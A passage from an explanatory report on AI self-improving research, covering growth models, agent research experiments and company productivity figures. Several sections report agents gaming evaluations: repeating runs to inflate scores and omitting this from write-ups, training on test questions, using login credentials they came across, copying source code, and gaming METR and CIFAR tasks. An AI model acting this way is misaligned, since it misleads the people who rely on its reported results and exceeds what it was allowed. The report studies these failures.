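With the highest estimate, the loop would already have passed the threshold at 9%. Some of these figures cover only the initial training on text, so they don't all measure the same thing. Research effort may also be growing faster now that companies run many more coding agents, which would raise the threshold again.

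*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also describes a way to check the 9% without asking engineers. It treats the AI workforce as the number of agents multiplied by their quality. The gain from an extra index point then equals the share of research spending that goes on running agents, multiplied by a factor that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. Even with the higher factor, running agents would have to take up about half of research spending for the gain to reach the 15% threshold, and about 30% for it to reach 9%. AI companies don't publish this share, but the paper's guess is that it is still low. This suggests that the true gain is below 9%, unless spending greatly understates what agents contribute, as Cunningham has argued elsewhere.

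In a note on METR's website, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list the same possible bottlenecks and say the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them. The estimates make it somewhat more likely than not that the loop was below the threshold in mid-2026, but they provide very little evidence about 2028.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

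An index that averages many test scores combines different abilities into one number, but the loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. The paper therefore separates narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate does not include broad capabilities.

Broad capabilities also accelerate only if gains in algorithms continue to help enough with other work. In the 20% case, the total for algorithms is 1.3. If every 1% gain in efficiency also makes later gains 0.4% less useful for other work, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9. AI research then accelerates while progress in other work slows, which is a more exact version of Reed's prediction. To settle their disagreement, Reed and Davidson would have to measure how much gains in algorithms continue to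 help with other work.

Cunningham and his co-authors think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is the more likely of the two in the near term. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to other work that computers can check, including much of mathematics and programming. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit this expectation well. Cunningham and his co-authors also describe how the division could end suddenly, if a system pursuing higher test scores found a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use.

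### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

The calibration leaves out a feedback loop through revenue, in which better AI earns money that buys chips and data, which are used to make better AI. This loop can run inside one company or across a whole economy, and the paper excludes it mostly because it is slower.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) paper, appeared on the same day as Clark's essay. It models feedback between fields of research, since better chips help software research and better software helps chip design. It also models feedback from output to research budgets. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A week after his essay, Clark reported in *Import AI 456* how much automation explosive growth would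 take.

| What AI automates | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All sectors of the economy | 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | About 100% |

Automating software research alone is almost exactly enough to reach the threshold, and automating a little work elsewhere is enough to pass it. The estimated returns to hardware research are about five times those to software research, so automating one task in chip design does as much as automating five in software. In the paper's main simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of work elsewhere, and a singularity arrives in about six years.

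This simulation starts with software research already automated. If AI reached that point at the end of 2028, in line with Clark's forecast, the model's singularity would come around the end of 2034, so even in a highly favourable economic model there are years between automated software research and the singularity. The hardware result also assumes that better chip designs become working chips, which requires factories. Reed's doubts about recording the know-how at TSMC apply much more to making those chips than to training one successor.

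Clark found the feedback across the whole economy the surprising part, because it meant that the broad spread of automation could itself produce an "economic singularity". He took the paper as more evidence that humanity could be heading for a radical future. He disclosed that Anton Korinek, one of its authors, now works with him at Anthropic, and said neither man knew about the other's work when they published. The connection is a reason to look for independent estimates, though the other authors include Davidson, who had been publishing on this question for years, and Basil Halperin, who also co-wrote the more cautious paper.

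The two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the loop's strength at about 0.59 while AI only assists researchers. Davidson and colleagues' NBER paper models how strong it would be after full automation, when doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress then continues at a constant pace if the return to research is 1, the same threshold that the NBER paper reports for software alone. The explosion in that paper comes from including hardware and money, which Cunningham's calibration leaves out.

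Both results for software depend on the return to research being close to 1, and a shortage of experiments could put even full automation below the threshold. According to the NBER paper, bottlenecks don't overturn its result if task automation advances fast enough. That is a sensible answer to a shortage of human labour, because AI can take over the remaining tasks one by one, but a weaker answer to a shortage of chips, because automating another task doesn't supply more chips unless the extra output pays for them.

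### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli examines the tasks that remain for humans in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Most earlier models count research in units of labour, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, AI either can or can't do each research task, and more copies don't help with the tasks it can't do.

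AI then has to improve in two ways at once. Capability, in his sense, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. If only efficiency improves, AI produces more and more of what it can already do, and people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and soon gains little. With chips and staff fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if both conditions hold:

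- efficiency return = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input > 1
- capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth in research input] > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, now between research tasks. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so he estimates the human-only share from METR's time horizons. He assumes a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of this progress that came from extra training compute, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

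Both returns exceed 1, but the return for efficiency only just does. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the ranges in the literature, and progress exploded in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% is not a probability, because the ranges only reflect how much published estimates vary. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Progress exploded in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

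His estimate of the efficiency return is probably too high, because it attributes all the progress to growth in research staff, when experiment compute was growing too. With Ho's guess at the weight of compute, the estimate falls to about a third of its value. The three papers' agreement on a value near 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they use many of the same estimates of algorithmic progress and company headcount.

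The capability return depends on AI becoming able to do every research task as its time horizon grows. That condition fails if AI can never do some task, such as choosing a research problem, however long its time horizon. But suppose 5% of research tasks stay human permanently, all the staff move to them, and AI labour on everything else is unlimited. In Tadepalli's formula, research could still reach 20 times the human-only level if tasks can't substitute for one another at all, which is the same ceiling that Amdahl's law gives. At his preferred σ of 0.61, the ceiling is around 2,000 times. A few essential human tasks would therefore stop progress from accelerating forever, but they might not slow it much in the first few years.

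His model never reaches full automation, because the human share only shrinks towards zero, but progress can still explode. On these assumptions, the loop could accelerate before Clark's milestone, while people still do a small but vital part of the work.

### A large speed-up without a runaway loop

All of these thresholds concern whether progress keeps accelerating with fixed chips and staff. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out that even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, replacing human researchers with a much larger and faster AI workforce would speed it up a great deal. Davidson credits him with the point in *Speed-up calculator* and turns it into a simple formula.

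Suppose that a 1% improvement in software produces enough extra research to improve software by another 0.7%, which is a feedback strength of 0.7. That produces a further 0.49%, then 0.34%, and so on. The gains shrink, so there is no explosion, but together they come to 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, times the original improvement. A feedback strength of 0.5 gives 2 times, and 0.9 gives 10 times. Near the threshold of 1, a small error in the strength causes a large error in the total, so the formula is not much use to anyone who knows only that the strength is "about 1".

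Davidson's calculator assumes that training and inference compute keep growing at a constant rate after automation. An AI workforce can then grow faster than today's human one, because new chips can run more AI researchers and larger training runs make those researchers better. With his quick best guesses for this effect and the feedback together, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half, overall AI progress becomes 2.1 times as fast.

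*Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports that Greenblatt, assuming a feedback strength of 0.7 and no growth in compute, gets 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year after full automation. He notes that AI systems will have been speeding up research for some time by then and will have used up some of the easy improvements. Measured against the systems of eight months earlier instead of against people working alone, the gain on his parameters is about 2.5 years of progress in the first year. For comparison, he uses a run of the AI Futures Project's model that narrowly misses a runaway loop, which gives a little over two years.

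Doubling or tripling the pace would matter a great deal, so critics can't easily dismiss Clark's milestone by saying the loop will fizzle out. But it would be much less than an intelligence explosion. In METR's 2025 pilot study, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8%. Davidson's figure of 2.1 would fall short of a tripling.

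The size of the initial jump rests largely on intuition. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, make the same argument from symmetry as Davidson's reader, who imagined a slower OpenAI, and the same objection applies. One reader of Greenblatt's argument asked why AI researchers that merely matched human ones would need half or a quarter as many experiments per success. The AIs might have better judgment because they could study the records of every past experiment, but the formula assumes such gains without explaining them.

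Another reader thought there might be no speed-up. Today's models reason quickly, but they acquire deep new skills only when a company trains the next version. If that stays true, a model could train its successor without help, but it could still take months for the successor to learn what the last round of research discovered. Greenblatt's supporters can reply that an AI able to do all of today's research would probably also find a faster way to learn. If it didn't, Clark's milestone would still arrive on time, but the interval between models would stay about the same.

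## Experiments that give AI agents research to do

Formulas for a runaway loop assume that AI systems can do a researcher's job. During 2026, several groups tested this more directly by giving agents a research problem, a budget and chips, then judging their work. Critics such as Rao expected agents to manage the engineering but not the judgment. The experiments mostly support these critics, but AI's results in mathematics that autumn make it hard to attribute the agents' shortcomings to a lack of new ideas.

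### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique that humans recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and told each to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. It had to think of the ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

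On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Owen's (2026) longer report of the same title puts it at 2%.

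Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above a typical run by luck alone. The transcripts show that both models knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models also described their mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms did little, and barely credited the earlier work they drew on.

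Rao's argument about reliability concerns failures like these, which look like success. Epoch AI's staff caught them by checking every result. In a loop without people, another agent would have to do the checking, or the next round of research would build on a method that doesn't work.

While Epoch AI was finishing its analysis, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the method, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. A high score from these models may come from memory, so we can't infer from it whether they could have invented the technique. But even models that knew the paper or were given its full text did not match the original result, and Owen and Bye conclude that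 carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them.

That complicates the division between engineering and judgment. Even rebuilding a published method, which can look like pure engineering, takes judgment, because a researcher whose first attempts fail has to decide whether the idea or the code is at fault. Fable 5.1 seems to have made the wrong decision about a method that other people had already shown to work.

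The comparison is hard on the models in one respect, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human attempts at a new training method fail too. It would be fairer to ask how many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would have matched SDPO. An AI company could also run a hundred attempts and keep the best one, provided it could identify it, which inflated write-ups make much harder.

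### Answering an unpublished question

Epoch AI's agents had a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no such number. The questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

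Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, credits for GPUs and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed before the runs had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, so the engineering went better than most of them expected.

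Both papers earned clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. The agents began with hypotheses much like those of the original authors, then abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had concluded no signal from inside the model could work after only a few had failed. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre and suspected that the agent had settled on its claims after seeing the results. Both graders found the writing very hard to follow. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

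The agents had time and money left. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs used $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets. The agents' own AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to start again with a better idea or better data.

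This weakens the simplest answer to Rao, that an agent can catch its mistakes by having another agent check its work. Here the checker objected, but the agent didn't act on it. Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell how good the checkers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI system had written the work, and had answered the same questions themselves by other methods. Neither the small sample nor the choice of graders seems likely to explain scores this low. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

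A greater difficulty is that writing a good conference paper is different from building a good model. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. Clark thinks frontier development is mostly scaling, fixing and varying what already works. If he is right, an agent that can't write a paper good enough for NeurIPS could still build a successor, because that work doesn't require an original, readable paper. But an agent that abandons good ideas after weak tests, or stops with most of its budget unspent, would also waste chances when building a model.

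Sherburn found that the best model needed less experiment compute than human experts, which seems to conflict with the evidence above, but the tasks were different. Sherburn supplied the problem and usually the scoring rule, and Opus 5.0 did much worse without the rule. Sherburn's best result also came from the newer Opus 5.5. So models may already be good at choosing the next experiment when they know what counts as progress, but still poor at deciding whether they have answered a question.

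### The benchmarks Rao cited

Rao's evidence in May came from standard tests, and two of them bear directly on Clark's forecast. One, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), tests how well agents build large software. An agent gets a working program and its manual, but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which processes video, and SQLite, a widely used database. Hidden tests compare the copy with the original.

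None of the nine models tested fully reproduced any program. The best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Full reproduction is a strict standard, because a single failed test counts as failure and the median program has 770 tests. If a copy had a 99.5% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 only about 2% of the time. The attempts were also very cheap, costing an average of $3.81 per program with Opus 4.7 and 33 cents with GPT-5.4, so these scores can't show what an expensive attempt with many agents would achieve.

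PostTrainBench is closer to AI building its own successor. An agent gets one GPU, a small language model and ten hours to raise that model's scores on several tests. According to *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, agents made progress in the spring but stayed far below strong human results. Some cheated by training on the test questions, downloading models that someone else had already trained, or exploiting login credentials they had come across.

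Cheating was common in ProgramBench too when agents had the chance. The main test blocks internet access. When Yang and colleagues allowed it but told the agents not to cheat, AI judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for three of the four models, usually because the agent had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of these models' tasks, so the true rate is uncertain. If an agent copies its answer from the internet, its score doesn't show whether it could have written the program itself, though it may still be a useful programmer.

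The *Vals RSI Index*, which the AI testing company Vals AI updated in October, is a later test that resembles PostTrainBench but uses better hardware. Agents had sixteen GPUs, 30 hours and full internet access to improve an open model at financial research. The model started at 35.4%. Seven of the 27 agents raised its score, two left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Opus 5.5 did best, raising the score to 44.5%, compared with a reference score of 59.4% from another company's finished model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered the score to 3.5% after repeating 242 scripted examples to make 2,500 and choosing its final version with checks that barely measured whether the answers were right.

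Fable 5.1 trained two new versions of the model and found that neither gave better answers, so it reached 40% by submitting the original with better instructions. That was good research judgment, and a human researcher might well have done the same, but it means one of the seven successes involved no successful training.

Agents did better at pre-training, the initial training on text. Vals AI gave them 24 hours on one chip to improve a small text predictor, and Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon all beat a published human result. That result dates from 2019, and the best agents mostly combined techniques that people had published. Running more experiments did not reliably produce better models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 114 and finished behind most of the others, while Fable 5.1 ran 47 and nearly matched the human result.

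Prime Intellect found the same pattern when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT without internet access. No agent found a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest. These results fit Clark's view that an AI system can make progress without brilliant ideas, but they also fit the critics' view that research judgment matters, because agents with the same chips and much the same published knowledge got very different results.

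### Whether hard tests fall within months

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, an essay written soon after Clark's, called Rao's use of these tests "a very weak argument". It said that a hundred times since 2022, researchers have introduced an impossible test, every model has failed it, and new models have scored nearly 100% a few months later. It said models might reach 100% on ProgramBench by the end of 2026.

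The pattern is real. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows that on 1 September Opus 5 was solving 97% of the problems on a test of software repairs that was one of Clark's main pieces of evidence. Vals AI has since archived the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In the ProgramBench paper, no model had solved any of the programs, but Lieret (2026) announced by 12 May, six days after the date on the paper, that GPT-5.5 had solved the first one.

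But one solved program is far from 200. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives that September model a score of 7%, the third best of 66. Reaching 100% by December would take an extraordinary jump. The essay was also wrong about how close models were in May. It said Opus 4.7 could do nearly all parts of most tasks, but the model passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks. So far, the forecast about months has held for some tests but not for the one the author named.

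A high test score also doesn't prove that a model can do the job the test is meant to represent. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the organisation's own work. The six included the two models that led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

Better models can make a test harder to interpret even before they reach the upper limit of what it can measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, the model cheated on several of the most informative long tasks. Excluding those attempts, METR estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with an error range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider this estimate reliable, and it judged from other evidence that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It is therefore hard to tell how close newer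 models are to the time horizon of about 160 hours that they might need to do 12-hour tasks reliably. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar problem in a race to train a small image classifier. Fable made real improvements but also exploited the rules, both knowingly and by accident, and people had to regrade much of its work.

### Code that passes and code that people would keep

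Reed's case against test scores relied partly on a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI code changes that pass automatic grading. Maintainers look after a shared program and care whether others can understand and extend it. A newer test measures a similar gap. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives each model two scores. The basic score counts working solutions, and the "tasteful" score also reflects their design.

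| Model | Basic score | Tasteful score | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic score and last on the tasteful score, so a laboratory that chose its programming agent by automatic tests alone might choose the wrong one. The gap between the two scores varies a lot between models, which suggests that training can reduce it. Ehrenberg's figures come from a scoring guide and a judge of taste, not from the people who would have to maintain the code, so they don't replicate the maintainers' verdicts.

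Clumsy code is a small obstacle to Clark's milestone, because an AI system has built a successor if its code trains a better model. Clumsy code matters more if the process repeats for many generations, because each new agent has to change the code it inherits from the last.

### Mathematics and the question of new ideas

AI agents' success in mathematics in autumn 2026 is evidence against the claim that they fail at research because they can't have major new ideas, since that inability should make them fail in mathematics too. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge found the proof with Claude and said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the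 finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions on which computer scientists had based many other results. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take time proportional to the square of the list's length, and researchers had assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. The new method reduces it to 1.9992. For the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem, which is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

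In May, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* presented solving theoretical problems as the last obstacle to AI's self-improvement. These results remove most of the reason to think that AI can't produce major new ideas. They are weaker evidence that AI can choose which problems to work on, since people had posed these questions long before.

Part of the contrast with AI research is probably that a mathematical proof can be checked easily and with certainty. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities say they certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

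Training experiments have noisier results. Suppose a new method raises the average score by one point, and scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 16 runs with the new method and 16 with the old. Detecting a half-point improvement takes about 63 runs with each.

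But cost can't explain everything, because Kirgis and colleagues' agents left more than half of their model budgets unspent, and Epoch AI's agents spent some of their chip time trying to get lucky scores. How certain the check is probably matters more than how much it costs. An agent can't get past a proof checker with a caveat or a lucky run, but it can write up a weak experiment as a finding and move on.

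Some agents handled uncertain checks well. In another of Vals AI's tasks, agents had to improve the software around an AI judge of web applications. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max found that identical versions received different scores, so it tested unchanged copies alongside its new versions to measure the noise, and rejected several changes that had looked like improvements. Careful measurement helped it avoid false conclusions, but it still had to work out what to try, and its final result was only middling.

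The amount of effort also differed. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, though credit for the solution is in dispute. That is roughly 6,000 times the agent-hours in one of Kirgis and colleagues' six-day runs, not counting their helper agents, so it is unsurprising that the larger effort achieved more. But copying it in AI research would be expensive. If each of 10,000 agents had the 3,000 GPU-hours that Epoch AI allowed, together they would use 30 million, nearly three times the chip-hours of Reflection's Beam training run. So costly tests do become the limit once a company tries to solve research problems by running very large numbers of agents.

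The two fields also reward different results. Ignoring any fixed overhead, reducing the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save about 2% of the work on a list of a trillion numbers. The discovery is important because it disproves a widely held assumption, not for its practical value. A training method with a similar practical benefit would be useless to an AI company. The best model at mathematics is also not always the best at software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

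### From a small task to a frontier run

Agents' performance on small tasks is good evidence that AI engineering is becoming automated. Agents set up machines, ran experiments for days and repaired most of what broke, and nothing suggests that people will have to do this work again. Small tasks can also reveal bad habits. If an agent drops a sound idea after one weak test when tests are quick and cheap, there is no obvious reason to expect it to persist when they are slow and expensive.

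Those failures don't show that an AI company would fail with the same model. Most of the tests used a single run and ordinary agent software, while a company could use many agents, private records of past experiments and tools built for its own code. Models are also improving quickly. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8. In Vals AI's post-training task, that model left the score unchanged, while Opus 5.5 achieved the best result. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have.

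Success on a small task is harder to extend to large-scale training. Vals AI's text predictor had to finish training in half an hour on one chip, so an agent could try dozens of versions in a day. Training Beam took eight weeks and 11 million chip-hours, more than 3,000 times the allowance in Epoch AI's experiment. At that size, a company can't keep repeating the final run until it gets a good score. Thousands of chips also fail in ways that one chip doesn't, and the finished model has to improve at many things at once. An agent could beat every human on small tasks without having faced these problems.

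Some experiments fall between small tests and a frontier run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has already post-trained a smaller commercial model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes the prompt it was given as fairly underspecified. Outsiders could learn more from an experiment that gave agents and human teams the same open problem at several sizes, such as 10, 1,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. If the agents did as well against people at each size, that would be a reason to expect them to cope with a frontier run. If they won at 10 GPU-hours but lost at 100,000, high scores on small tests would be a poor guide to Clark's milestone.

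## What AI companies' own records show

Outsiders' tests can't show what agents achieve with an AI company's private tools, records and chips. The companies' own figures might, but the two fullest sets seem to conflict. Anthropic found that its staff were producing several times as much as before, while Google DeepMind found that its models were improving at about the same rate as before.

### What Anthropic counted

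On 4 June 2026, a month after his forecast, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself*, his side's fullest answer to the bottleneck objections. They report that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This is the share of lines in production that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

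These figures are hard to turn into a measure of human effort. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times as much code, the other 20% was 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers were surely not typing more than before (one hadn't written any code for about five months), so much of that 20% must be code that Anthropic failed to trace to Claude or that other programs generated. Favaro and Clark acknowledge both problems and say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

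The fourfold figure that Cunningham and his co-authors used in their 9% calibration comes from a March poll by Anthropic. It asked 130 people on the company's research teams to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

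Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No company would have paid someone to spend four years on this, so the fixes should not be counted as four years of progress towards the next model.

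Only one of the trends Favaro and Clark cite concerns how fast models improve. The length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. That is eightfold growth per year, up from 3.3-fold. AI's help with research may not have caused this acceleration, because companies were also expanding reinforcement learning, which could produce the same effect even if human researchers did all the work.

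### Which objections Anthropic's figures meet

Rao and Lambert had already granted that AI was automating engineering, and these figures strongly support this. They also help answer Rao's objection that a 50% success rate is too low a standard. Favaro and Clark note that the trend in task length looks the same at 80% reliability. Within Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May. In one of these tasks, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. Rao had listed finding out why large training runs fail as work that someone still had to do.

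However, a Claude model determined which sessions counted as successes, and an engineer was available when a session went wrong. An agent building a successor alone would have to detect its own failures.

Anthropic also tested research judgment. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

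Beating a known mistake is a low standard. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a model made every decision, winning 64% of the time when the researcher had chosen poorly and 20% when the researcher had chosen well. It would lose more often than it won if the researcher chose well more than about a third of the time, as a good researcher presumably does. The test is therefore better evidence that models' judgment is improving than that it has caught up with people's.

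The agents did much better in an experiment with a fixed score. Anthropic gave a team of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. If the humans worked ordinary weeks, the agents had roughly ten times as many hours, but each agent cost only about $22.50 an hour. The agents also designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Critics expect this kind of failure when a promising idea is tried beyond small tests.

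Favaro and Clark argue that even if Claude never acquires good research judgment, people could spend their time on the few percent of work that consists of choosing directions, and each person would direct far more work than before. They say that this still implies "compounding acceleration". The speed-up would be large, but by Amdahl's law it would have a ceiling unless the human share of the work kept shrinking. Anthropic had also begun to produce far more ideas and projects than it could pursue, and more ideas don't help much if there aren't enough people or chips to work through the existing ones.

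Human code review is another new bottleneck at Anthropic, but it looks easier to relieve. The company ran an automated reviewer on old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The reviewer would have been a useful second check on excellent engineers, but it would have missed the other two thirds.

Favaro and Clark largely concede the compute objection. They write that research at scale depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. They expect that if AI systems did all the work, the pace of progress would depend on either compute or how quickly the systems found more efficient algorithms. That would limit the speed of AI self-improvement but not prevent Clark's milestone.

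The companies' records contain less about Reed's argument that the loop would lack real-world data. The companies expect an automated AI researcher's skills to transfer to the rest of science, but their evidence comes from software and AI research, where Anthropic has plenty of data. They do accept that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

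Google DeepMind came closer to the critics' concern by asking whether automation had sped up the whole process of making better models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with the model in October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved.

The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, close to Anthropic's share. But people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and a person checked every change before release. The company's survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists found that people remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training.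 The finding on diagnosis contrasts with Anthropic's story about the crashing jobs, but one success at one company is weak evidence of how often agents can diagnose such problems.

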